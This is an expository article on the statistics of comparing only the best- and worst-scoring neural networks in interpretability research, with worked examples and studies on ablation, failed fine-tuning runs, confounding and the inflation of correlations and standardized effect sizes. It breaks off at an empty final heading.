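# Comparing only the best and worst models in interpretability research: selection effects and inflated effect sizes

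## What a comparison of the best and worst models involves

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing only records their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly these words. One question in this field is why some networks perform better than others with the same design. A natural way to study this is to train or collect many networks, select the best and the worst, and look inside both groups for a difference.

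Researchers were comparing only the extremes of a group before neural networks existed. In a study published in 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and the six least intelligent children from a class of 32 on a set of mental tests. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, cite this study as an early example of the method, which psychologists have used ever since and statisticians have criticized for nearly as long.

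### Runs, scores and internal measures

A neural network computes with many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the network does its task well. A run is one complete training of a model from a given random seed and hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the size of each adjustment. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training. In the fifty small language models studied in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), it controls the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same data, design and training method but end with different weights.

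A checkpoint is the saved weights of a run at one point in training. Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints. Most comparisons use only the last one, which is sensible because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other far more than checkpoints from separate runs do. Counting several checkpoints from one run as independent models overstates the evidence.

The score is the performance number that ranks the models. It may be test accuracy on images or, as in PolyPythias, average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tasks. The internal measure is a quantity that the researcher reads from inside the model, usually from its activations, the values that its units take while it processes an input. Researchers most often obtain one in two ways:

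- Ablation switches off part of the network and records how much performance falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this by clamping the activity of chosen units to a fixed value.
- Probing trains a small classifier on the activations to see whether some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, can be read off from them. The accuracy of the classifier is then the internal measure.

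The result of an ablation depends on how it is done. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping a unit to its average activity did more damage than clamping it to zero, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among several often unstated choices that change the results of such interventions. A comparison between models therefore needs to use the same ablation procedure for all of them. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so higher probe accuracy in the better models does not necessarily mean that they rely on that information.

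### From a pool of models to a conclusion

The procedure has six steps.

1. Build a pool: train many runs with different seeds, and perhaps different hyperparameters, or gather models that other people have released.
2. Score every model in the pool on the same test and rank them.
3. Keep the two ends of the ranking, say the five best and the five worst, and set the middle aside.
4. Take the internal measure on the models kept.
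5. Compare the two groups, usually by their averages.
6. Infer from the difference what makes a model good.

Five of these steps produce models or numbers. The last is an argument, and most of the trouble lies there.

Researchers usually leave out the middle models because close internal analysis can take weeks of skilled work, whereas scoring a model means running a test that needs no human attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that analyzing a circuit, the set of components that together carry out one task, has typically taken substantial time and several researchers. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software can now locate circuits efficiently, but explaining what the components do remains labor-intensive. They had AI agents explain the components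 of 84 small circuits whose workings were known in advance. The best agent assigned the right role to 79 percent of the components, and the failures arose mostly when the agents had to test their own hypotheses.

The analysis also takes computing power. Sparse dictionary learning, a popular way of breaking activations into simpler pieces, requires training an extra network for every layer studied, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this network typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

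A laboratory may be able to score 200 models but examine only ten closely, so it has to choose which ten. Fowler (1992), in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, describes the same problem in psychology, where one measurement is cheap enough to take on everyone and a second is complex and expensive. If the relation between the two is roughly a straight line, ten cases from the top and bottom of the first measurement give a better chance of detecting it, known as statistical power, than ten drawn at random.

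Measuring only the best and worst models to save effort makes sense only when the internal measure takes a lot of time or compute. Many ablations and probes run automatically once someone has written the code. Morcos and colleagues compared the five best of 200 image classifiers with the five worst, but they also computed their ablation measure for all 200.

### Four designs that look alike

In an extreme-groups comparison, the researcher takes the internal measure only on the highest and lowest scorers, leaving the middle unmeasured. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, classes the design as observational because the researcher measures people on the selecting variable and does not assign them to a condition. Researchers don't assign models to be good or bad either, so the top group also differs from the bottom group in whatever else made its models good.

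Post hoc subgrouping produces the same two groups and the same chart, but the researcher measures every model first and discards the middle before the analysis. This saves no measurement work and gains no power. Preacher and colleagues emphasize that extreme groups have more power than a full-range sample *of the same size*. Ten models from the ends give more power than ten random models, but not more than the 200 they were drawn from. A reader can tell the two designs apart only if the paper states both how many models the researchers trained and how many they measured internally.

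A full-range analysis relates the score to the internal measure across the whole pool. For example, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models, which differed only in their seed, on statements about the geometry of the world's cities. They then trained each model further on a new task about angles and scored it on combinations of cities that the new task had not covered. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The paper calculates correlations over all 278 runs, although it also sorts them into four tiers, from 3 "super" runs to 216 "bad" ones, as a comparison between groups would. One internal measure, a probe for the answer taken before the further training, had a correlation of 0.32 with the score.

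Yang and Park call this kind of evidence correlational and then run an experiment that manipulates the supposed cause directly. They hypothesized that a model's internal map of the cities determines how well it later generalizes. They used one of the three best runs as a teacher and trained two poor runs to reproduce its activations at one layer. After this training, the poor runs' scores rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the same two runs to imitate the teacher's outputs instead, the scores stayed at 0.07.

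Some experiments transplant activations from a top-ranked run into bottom-ranked ones. These experiments use models from both ends of the ranking, but they measure the effect by comparing the same poor run with and without the transplanted activations. Other differences between good and poor runs cannot explain the result, because the researchers chose which copy received the activations.

Ablation, or switching off units, is an experiment on a single network that shows what those units do for that network. But comparing ablation results between good and bad networks is still an observational study of what makes networks good.

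### The arithmetic on eight invented models

Suppose a researcher trains eight image classifiers, scores them, and switches off the same fraction of units in each. The figures below are invented, and a real study would need more models, but eight are enough to define the quantities such studies report.

| Model | Score x: test accuracy (%) | Internal measure y: accuracy lost under ablation (points) |
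|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 28 |
| B | 82 | 19 |
| C | 83 | 25 |
| D | 84 | 17 |
| E | 86 | 23 |
| F | 87 | 17 |
| G | 88 | 13 |
| H | 90 | 18 |

The raw difference is the average internal measure of the best group minus that of the worst. With two models in each group, the best (G and H) average 15.5 and the worst (A and B) average 23.5, so the raw difference is −8. On average, the best models lose 8 fewer points than the worst when the units are removed.

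The raw slope is the change in the internal measure per unit of score, along the straight line that fits the points best. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages (85 and 20 here), the formula is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = −78 / 78 = −1.

Each additional point of test accuracy is associated with one point less damage. Test accuracy is the x variable because the researcher selects models on it, which doesn't imply that accuracy affects damage. The researcher usually hypothesizes the reverse, that a model's internals affect its performance.

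Both quantities are in the original units. A standardized effect is expressed relative to the spread in the sample, which allows comparison between studies with different scales. Cohen's d divides the raw difference by the typical spread within the groups. The variance of y is 40.5 within the worst pair and 12.5 within the best. The average of the two is 26.5, and its square root, the pooled standard deviation, is 5.15. Hence

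d = −8 / 5.15 = −1.55.

The correlation r rescales the slope by the standard deviations of the two variables, s_x and s_y:

r = b · s_x / s_y = −1 × 3.34 / 4.93 = −0.68.

It lies between −1 and 1, and its square, here 0.46, is the share of the variance in y that the line accounts for.

If we drop the middle four models and repeat the calculation on A, B, G and H, the slope is still −1, but the correlation moves from −0.68 to −0.76 because the remaining models are more spread out in score. Cohen's d also grows in magnitude, although the models themselves are unchanged. It is −0.97 when we compare the upper four models with the lower four, and −1.55 when we compare only A and B with G and H.

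### What such a study may claim

The weakest claim a study can make from this comparison is that the best and worst models differ. Two averages are nearly always unequal, so this claim has to mean that the difference would appear again among new models trained in the same way, and a study needs enough models in each group to rule out luck. A stronger claim also gives the direction of the difference, such as that better models lose less under ablation. Preacher and colleagues accept extreme groups as a useful tool for both claims, especially in pilot studies and early exploration.

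They do not accept this comparison for claims about standardized effect size. The d of −1.55 in the table describes two hand-picked pairs, and a reader who applies it to models in general will expect too large an effect. The raw slope is safer because selecting models by score leaves it unbiased as long as the relation is a straight line.

That condition is an even stronger claim, about the shape of the relationship, and data from the two ends cannot establish it. A researcher who knew only A, B, G and H could not tell a steady decline from a sudden drop somewhere between 82 and 88 percent, or from a curve that rises in the middle before it falls. These three shapes suggest quite different accounts of what improves as models get better.

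The strongest claim is that the internal property causes the performance. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate questions of association (do A and B go together?) from questions of intervention (does changing A change B?), and argue that evidence of association does not justify claims about intervention. An association between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a third factor causing both. In the invented pool, the table would look the same if a higher learning rate had raised accuracy and, separately, spread the work over more units.

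Measuring the models in the middle of the pool would establish the shape of the relationship between the property and the score, but not whether the property affects the score. Testing that requires changing the property and measuring the score again, as Yang and Park did. Even then, the causal claim may be broad. They conclude that the internal representation determines how well a run generalizes, but they could not say which property of the representation is responsible.

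## What published comparisons of strong and weak models found

Some neural networks generalize, meaning they do well on data outside their training set, while others mostly memorize their training examples. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues looked for internal differences between the two kinds. They reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network than learning a general pattern does. If so, switching off a few units at random should disrupt something important more often in a network that memorizes, and its accuracy should fall faster.

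They first tested this by shuffling some of the training labels, so that networks could fit those examples only by memorizing them. These networks lost accuracy faster under ablation, and the result held for three network designs on three sets of images. But shuffled labels are artificial, so this test left open whether networks trained on clean data differ in the same way.

### The five best and five worst of 200 classifiers

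Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. All 200 had the same eleven layers and were trained on the same images, but they differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The researchers scored each network by its generalization error, which is low when the network does well on new images.

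For the internal measure, the researchers switched off increasing numbers of feature maps, which are groups of units that detect one pattern anywhere in the image. They chose the maps in random order and recorded the network's accuracy at each step. They used the area under the resulting curve to measure robustness, since the area is larger when a network keeps its accuracy as more maps are removed.

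The five networks with the lowest error withstood ablation better than the five with the highest. When the researchers plotted all 200, however, the networks fell into clusters, with an abrupt shift from one level of robustness to another rather than a steady trend. The researchers suggest that the training procedure may arrive at a few kinds of solution. Within clusters, more robust networks still tended to have lower error, but the researchers do not report the size of this negative correlation.

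A separate experiment supports the direction of the 5-against-5 result. Morcos's team trained 192 more CIFAR-10 networks, two at each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). Robustness and test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914, which measures how closely two rankings agree without assuming a linear relationship. If the networks had split into a good half and a bad half, with no relationship inside either, the correlation would have been about 0.75, so the relationship evidently went beyond a two-way split.

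The researchers also checked whether robustness could be used to choose a model. They repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the most robust one. It was among the ten most accurate of the 48 in 98 percent of draws, among the top five in 83 percent, and the most accurate in 13 percent. Guessing would give 21, 10 and 2 percent. On average, its test accuracy was one point below that of the best setting drawn. Robustness therefore separates good settings from bad ones very well, but it is less effective at ranking the good ones.

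### What the learning rate does to the comparison

According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, the learning rate was varied so that the 200 networks would differ in how well they generalized. This is understandable, since comparing good and bad networks requires a spread of scores. But it also means that ranking the networks by score partly sorts them by learning rate. If the learning rate also affects robustness independently of generalization, it is a confounder, a third factor that influences both generalization and robustness.

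Suppose a researcher trains eight networks, four at a low learning rate and four at a high one. These invented results show two networks in each row:

| Learning rate | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost under ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 22 and 26 |
| Low | 82 | 22 and 26 |
| High | 88 | 12 and 16 |
| High | 90 | 12 and 16 |

The two best networks lose 14 points on average and the two worst lose 24, but the learning rate produces the whole difference. Among networks with the same learning rate, the more accurate ones lose as much as the less accurate ones. Measuring the middle networks too does not reveal this, because the correlation between accuracy and points lost is −0.90 over all eight networks.

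The same doubt applies to the correlation of 0.914, because the 192 networks varied in learning rate and batch size by design. The correlation shows that robust networks tend to be accurate, but not that robustness makes them accurate. A better test would compare the two networks at each setting to see whether the more accurate one also withstands ablation better, but Morcos and colleagues do not report this analysis. The correlation within the clusters is some evidence that learning rate doesn't fully explain the result, although learning rates may have varied within the clusters too.

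In the same paper, one training choice clearly affected the internal measure, robustness to ablation. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, were consistently and substantially more robust than networks without it. If batch normalization also improved the score, the best and worst models in a pool that mixed the two kinds of network would differ in robustness.

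This confounding matters for the claim that relying on few units makes a network generalize badly, but not for someone who only wants to pick a good model, because a confounded measure can still predict well.

### Two failed runs and an R² of 0.99

Runs that differ only in their seed avoid confounding by hyperparameters, but some may fail. The PolyPythias collection has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues used four tests on which all the models beat chance and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which were also the only runs with sudden jumps in training loss.

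The researchers then tested whether the history of a run's weights predicts its final score. They computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. For every run, they counted the checkpoints in each state and used these counts in a linear regression to predict the run's average score on the four tests.

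With ten runs and several predictors, R², the share of variance accounted for, averages well above zero even when the predictors are unrelated to the scores. The five counts add up to the same total for every run, so at most four can vary independently. If the scores were shuffled at random among the runs, R² would average 4/9, or about 0.44. The last column of the table below gives the probability that normally distributed noise would produce an R² at least as high as the one reported.

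| Parameters | Reported R² | Chance of reaching it with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.75 | 9% |
| 31 million | 0.64 | 20% |
| 70 million | 0.41 | 54% |
| 160 million | 0.03 | 98% |
| 410 million | 0.99 | below 0.01% |

At 160 million parameters, every run left the first state at the same step, so the calculation for that row uses three free predictors. Van der Wal and colleagues call only the 410-million-parameter result predictive, which is correct for the first four rows. But the tiny probability in the last row is misleading, because two failed runs do not resemble normally distributed noise.

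R² equals one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the scores from their average. A run that scores far below the others greatly increases the second sum. If the regression predicts that run's score accurately, R² is high even if it orders the other runs poorly.

The paper lists −0.57 and −2.80 for the two failed runs (seeds 3 and 4) and values between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. It labels these values regression coefficients, but a regression on state counts has one coefficient per state, not one per run. The values also average zero and vary about as much as predicted scores should. If they are predictions, the regression predicts nearly the same score for all eight normal runs. A yes-or-no variable that marks seed 4 accounts for 91 percent of the variance across the ten values, and marking seed 3 as well brings this above 99 percent.

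The paper gives no R² for the eight normal runs alone. With four free predictors and eight runs, R² would average 0.57 even if the predictors were unrelated to the outcome, so a moderately high value would be weak evidence of a real relationship.

In three further regressions, the researchers fitted the states on the models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters and applied them to the 410-million-parameter runs. R² was 0.96 or 0.97 each time, but these results are not independent confirmation, because the regressions predict the same ten scores as before, with the same two failures. States fitted on the 14-million-parameter models gave seed 4 a predicted score of −0.21, close to average, and R² fell to 0.18.

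The two runs with unusual weight histories also had the two lowest scores, which would happen by chance once in 45 times. Their weight histories began to diverge from the others long before their test scores dropped, so the method may help explain how training goes wrong. It explains little about why one healthy run does better than another.

### When the worst models are broken

The lowest-ranked models often include some whose training failed, and comparing them with the best models mostly shows the effects of that failure. This is especially common in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller task. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the random seeds that set the last layer's initial weights and the order of the data. On three of the tasks,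 some runs diverged and did little better than always giving the most frequent answer.

They also compared the seeds with the best and worst average scores. On two tasks, the distribution of scores had two separate peaks, one of which came from diverged runs, and a run with the worst seed was more likely to diverge than to learn. The best and worst seeds therefore differed mainly in how often training failed.

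All eight of their tests for a difference between the best and worst seeds were significant, but they used the same runs to choose the seeds and to test them. On the three smaller tasks, they had 25 seeds of each kind to choose from. If all 25 were equally good, the highest and lowest averages would still typically differ enough to give a p-value near 0.01. About half of the eight reported p-values are no smaller than selection alone would produce. The others, which go down to 0.000002, are much harder to explain by selection.

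*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) compared three failed fine-tuning runs with three successful ones. Earlier researchers had blamed such failures on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one, and the comparison seemed to support this explanation. The failed models had become much worse at BERT's original task of filling in missing words, while the successful ones had become only slightly worse. The damage was in the upper layers, since restoring about 10 of the 24 layers to their earlier weights often brought the skill back.

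Forgetting was a by-product of failed optimization. The researchers looked at the training error of ten failed runs and found it stuck near 0.69, the value for guessing between two answers. These models had not learned the new task, so learning it could not have displaced the old skill. In a failed run, the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had almost vanished in the lower layers but stayed large at the top. The upper layers kept changing without any progress on the task, which also explains why they lost the old skill. Without these checks, the researchers could have concluded that forgetting ruins fine-tuning.

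The researchers then restored a correction to the training algorithm that keeps its first steps small, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 3. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation of scores on a test of grammatical judgment fell from 25.6 to 1.8, and the average rose from 45.6 to 62.1. Changing the training in this way gives much stronger evidence about the cause than comparing failed and successful runs, but it does not separate the effect of forgetting from everything else the new settings affect.

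Training time confounded another popular explanation for unstable fine-tuning, that small datasets cause it. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and found many more failed runs, but with the same number of passes over less data, the models also trained for fewer steps. When they restored the original number of steps, nearly all the extra failures disappeared. The smaller datasets did lower the average score, but the shorter training was what made scores so variable.

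In a more recent example, training failures would have led to a false conclusion about how easy a model is to understand. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower means better text prediction), and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

One of Oskin's measures is how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it. By this measure, the three failed models were more legible than the three best, averaging 46.2 against 34.5. Another measure showed that the early layers of the failed models had lost more than half of the variety in their representations, and a collapsed model is easier to describe because less is going on inside it. Comparing the top three and bottom three on the first measure alone would suggest that good language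 models are harder to read.

Among the five successful models, legibility ranged only from 33.6 to 38.4. The weakest of the five had the highest value, which may hint at a real relation between performance and legibility, but five models are too few to tell. Oskin excluded the failed models on performance alone, before computing any legibility figures, but still printed their results, which let readers see how misleading the measure can be.

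### Different training, similar behavior

Removing failed runs does not make the remaining models comparable, because pools of released models often mix training methods, and each method can affect a model's internals in its own way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* using model organisms, which are models trained to show a chosen quirk so that researchers can test whether interpretability tools find it.

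The study trained 61 models with harmless quirks, starting from two language models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. The study used seven training methods, which differed in the kind of training data, how the model learned from it, and whether unrelated data was mixed in.

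A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. All but one small group came within 6 percentage points of a reference model. This is the reverse of comparing the best and worst models, because the behavior is nearly equal and the researchers look for differences inside the models.

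One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent of the time for models whose quirk came from examples mixed into an original stage of training rather than from a separate stage afterwards. The researchers also trained 96 "students" on text written by models that had a quirk or had been told to act one out. The students of trained models showed the quirk as often as their teachers, but the oracle succeeded on only 16.3 percent of them.

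Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was generally hard to detect. The method that left the clearest traces also varied between quirks and between the two base models, so a researcher cannot correct for the confounder by subtracting a fixed amount from every model trained in a certain way.

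Szablewski and colleagues show that two models can behave alike on the chosen test and look very different inside. If most of the top scorers in a pool share one training method and most of the bottom scorers share another, an internal contrast between them may reflect only the difference in training method. However, the study measured how easily a tool finds a quirk, which is a special kind of internal measure, and an ablation score may depend less on the training method.

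### Setting the property directly

Matching models on every known difference helps, but there may always be another. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by setting the internal property themselves during training. The property was class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class of images more than to others. For each unit they calculated

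SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favorite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

The 2018 paper had cast doubt on many researchers' view that selective units are a key to how networks work. In its CIFAR-10 networks, removing a selective unit tended to do *less* damage than removing an unselective one. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, mostly due to the early layers. Batch normalization also lowered selectivity, but it changes much else in a network. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation, or removing a unit, disturbs a network that learned to work with that unit. If several units do the same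 job, removing one may do no harm even though the job is essential. In either case, the researcher doesn't learn whether the network needed selective units in the first place.

So they added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = usual classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α pushes selectivity down during training, and a positive α pushes it up. The researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds at each value of α. Because they chose α themselves rather than sorting the networks by score afterwards, the groups' training did not differ systematically in any other way.

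In a ResNet18 network on the Tiny ImageNet image set, average selectivity without the extra term was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57 percent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 percent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Comparing only the network without the extra term and the one with α at −3 would have suggested that selectivity makes no difference to accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

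Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy in every network. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly 2 points. A third network, similar to the older VGG16 design, lost half a point when selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level. The safest conclusion is that these networks learn far more selectivity than they need, and that adding more hurts their performance.

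A network might satisfy the extra term by spreading selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last layers. It is harder to rule out that the extra term helps by changing something other than selectivity, since many mild constraints on training improve accuracy. The harm from a positive α shows that it matters whether the term raises or lowers selectivity, but it doesn't prove that selectivity itself is responsible for the gain. The experiment also doesn't test the original 5-against-5 result, which concerned robustness to ablation rather than selectivity.

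Yang and Park studied 278 small language models and used several direct interventions. Training error before fine-tuning varied by no more than 5 percent across the runs, so even the worst runs had not obviously failed. That error accounted for only 17 percent of the variance in how well the models later generalized. Only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest error were among the 15 that generalized well.

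Because the cities' positions were known, the researchers could give a model the correct map directly by adding each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout training. This raised the generalization score from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, the score stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the map's geometry, not from having an extra label for each city.

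Besides copying a top run's representation into two poor runs, they used 274 of the runs, good and bad, as teachers for a single poor run, training it each time to reproduce the teacher's activations. The poor run's score after this training had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own score, which was measured with the teacher's representation held nearly fixed during fine-tuning. This tests the causal claim across the whole range of runs, not just the best and worst, but in only one recipient.

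The result also held in ordinary language models. In Pythia models with 160 million parameters, a weak seed scored 0.403 on questions that require two linked facts when a strong seed's representation was copied into it, compared with 0.256 when its own was copied. At 410 million parameters, the strong seed's representation did better in 22 of 24 settings. This worked only with the deep layers, and copying the early layers transferred nothing.

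## How choosing the extremes enlarges a standardized effect

Failed runs and differences in training can mislead a researcher who compares only the best and worst models, but this selection changes the results even without those problems. Suppose the internal measure is linearly related to the score, with random scatter, and nothing else differs between the models. Keeping only the two ends of the ranking still enlarges the correlation and Cohen's d, as it did for the eight invented classifiers. The size of the increase depends mainly on how small a share of the pool the researcher keeps.

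### From the cut-off to the correlation

The algebra is easiest if the score and the internal measure are both standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the pool. Let ρ be their correlation in the whole pool, and suppose that the scores are normally distributed. A model's internal measure is then ρ times its score plus scatter unrelated to the score. The scatter has a variance of 1 − ρ², so the internal measure has a total variance of 1.

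Now the researcher keeps a share p of the pool at each end. Let x be the distance from the average score to either cut-off, in standard deviations, and h the height of the normal curve at x. For the top and bottom quarters, p is 0.25, x is 0.674 and h is 0.318.

Dropping the middle leaves scores that are more spread out. Their average is still 0, because the two ends balance, so their variance is simply the average squared score in either tail. Integrating z² under the normal curve from x upward gives xh + p, and dividing by p gives

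u² = 1 + xh/p.

The score had a variance of 1 before selection, so selection multiplies the variance by u². This factor is 1.86 when only the top and bottom quarters are kept.

The covariance of the score and the internal measure, which is the slope times the variance of the score, rises from ρ to ρu². The variance of the internal measure rises from 1 to ρ²u² + 1 − ρ², because the part that follows the score has grown and the scatter has not. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation among the selected models:

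r = ρu / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1)).

Cohen's d needs one more quantity. The average score in the upper tail is h/p, so the two groups lie 2h/p apart in score and 2ρh/p apart in the internal measure. Dividing this difference by the spread within the groups gives

d = (2ρh/p) / √(1 + ρ²(xh/p − h²/p²)).

For modest correlations the square root stays close to 1, so d grows almost in proportion to the distance between the groups.

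### A true correlation of 0.30

The table applies these formulas to a pool in which the correlation is 0.30.

| Models kept | From a pool of 200 | u² | Raw slope | Correlation r | Variance explained | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower half | 100 and 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.0% | 0.49 |
| Outer thirds | 67 and 67 | 1.47 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 12.7% | 0.68 |
| Outer quarters | 50 and 50 | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 15.5% | 0.79 |
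| Outer tenths | 20 and 20 | 3.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 24.3% | 1.09 |
| Outer 2.5 percent | 5 and 5 | 5.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 35.6% | 1.46 |

The relation is the same in every row. By psychologists' rules of thumb, a correlation of 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large, so a researcher who compares the five best and five worst of 200 models would describe a medium relation as very strong. The share of variance explained is four times too high. These figures are averages for a very large pool. A pool of exactly 200 gives slightly lower values, and a single sample of ten models can give values far above or below them.

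Preacher and colleagues found the same pattern by simulation. For each of 51 true correlations from 0 to 1, they generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases and compared the full-range correlation with the one from the outer thirds or quarters. Using only the extremes increased the correlation very little when the true value was near 0 or 1, and substantially in between. Preacher puts the peak near a correlation of 0.5, where the formula gives an increase of 0.12 for quarters. With only 2.5 percent of cases in each tail, the peak is at about 0.4, where the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.72.

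Selecting the extremes inflates weak correlations the most in relative terms. A true correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.23 when only the best 5 and worst 5 of 200 models are compared, which raises the variance explained from 1 percent to more than 5 percent. A true correlation of zero stays at zero on average, however few models are taken from each end, so the selection does not create a linear relation where none exists.

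The same thing happens in real data. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) treated about 29,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, as a population and drew samples with different mixes of ages. The standardized effect of age on gray matter volume was 60 percent larger when they drew mostly from the young and old ends of the age range than when they drew mostly from the middle. Both kinds of sample came from the same population, with the same relationship between age and gray matter, so the difference came from the sampling.

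### Why the raw slope stays put

Selecting models by score doesn't change the slope because the selection ignores the internal measure. For example, the researcher keeps or drops models with 88 percent test accuracy based on that score alone, without knowing what an ablation would show, so those in the study are a fair sample of all models at that accuracy. Apart from chance, their average internal measure matches the average for all such models. The same holds at every other score the researcher keeps. If these averages lie on a straight line across the whole pool, the ones that remain lie on the same line, so removing the middle scores doesn't change its slope. Algebraically, selection multiplies both the covariance between the two measures and the variance of the score by u², which cancels when the covariance is divided by the variance.

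None of this requires the scores to be normally distributed. In an explanation on *Dichot Not*, a teaching page from East Carolina University, the psychologist Gary McClelland points out that ordinary regression gives an unbiased slope whatever the distribution of the variable used for selection.

The raw difference between the groups is less stable than the slope. In the table's last row, the groups differ by 1.40 in the internal measure, compared with 0.48 for a split into halves, only because they lie further apart in score. If a paper reports each group's average score and average internal measure, a reader can get the slope by dividing the difference in the internal measure by the difference in score. For the eight invented classifiers in the first section, the best pair lost 8 fewer points under ablation than the worst pair and scored 8 points higher, which again gives a slope of −1.

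Selecting models by score leaves only one slope stable, the change in the internal measure per unit of score. Researchers are often more interested in the reverse, how much better a model scores for each unit of the internal measure. Selection inflates that slope because the models were chosen on the quantity it predicts. On the standard scale with a true correlation of 0.30, it is 0.30 in the whole pool and 1.19 among the outer 2.5 percent, almost four times too steep. A claim such as "each additional point of robustness goes with four tenths of a point of accuracy" is therefore as exposed to inflation as a correlation, even though it is in the original units.

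### Working back to the whole pool

The formula for r can be solved for ρ, which gives

ρ = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²)).

For the comparison of the best 5 and worst 5 of 200 models, r is 0.60 and u² is 5.58. The quantity under the root is 0.36 + 5.58 × 0.64 = 3.93. Its square root is 1.98, and 0.60 / 1.98 = 0.30.

The statistician Karl Pearson published a formula of this kind in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the correlations between organs. Researchers usually use it to correct the opposite error, a correlation that is too weak because the sample varies too little. For example, if an employer hires only applicants with high test results, the results of those hired vary little and correlate less with their later work than they would if every applicant were hired. Preacher and colleagues note that the formula also corrects for extreme groups, but they had not seen a recent study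 use it that way.

The correction assumes that one straight line describes the whole pool, including the unmeasured models, that the scatter around the line is equally large at all scores, and that the researcher chose models by score alone. If the researcher also passed over a top model because its activations looked odd, the calculation no longer holds. Normality matters only for computing u² from p. A researcher who has scored every model in the pool can get u² directly by dividing the variance of the selected scores by the variance of all the scores. For the eight invented classifiers that ratio is 2.03, and the formula turns the correlation of −0.76 among the four extreme models into −0.64, compared with −0.68 among all eight.

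A corrected estimate is also no more precise than the original. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.89. Applying the formula to those limits gives a range of −0.02 to 0.64 for the whole pool, which covers everything from no relation to a strong one.

Kang and colleagues mention another remedy, weighted regression, which weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. It can recover the population's standardized effect from a sample that overrepresents the extremes. But a model with no chance of selection cannot receive a weight, so the method requires at least a few models from the middle of the ranking.

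### What the extremes add to power

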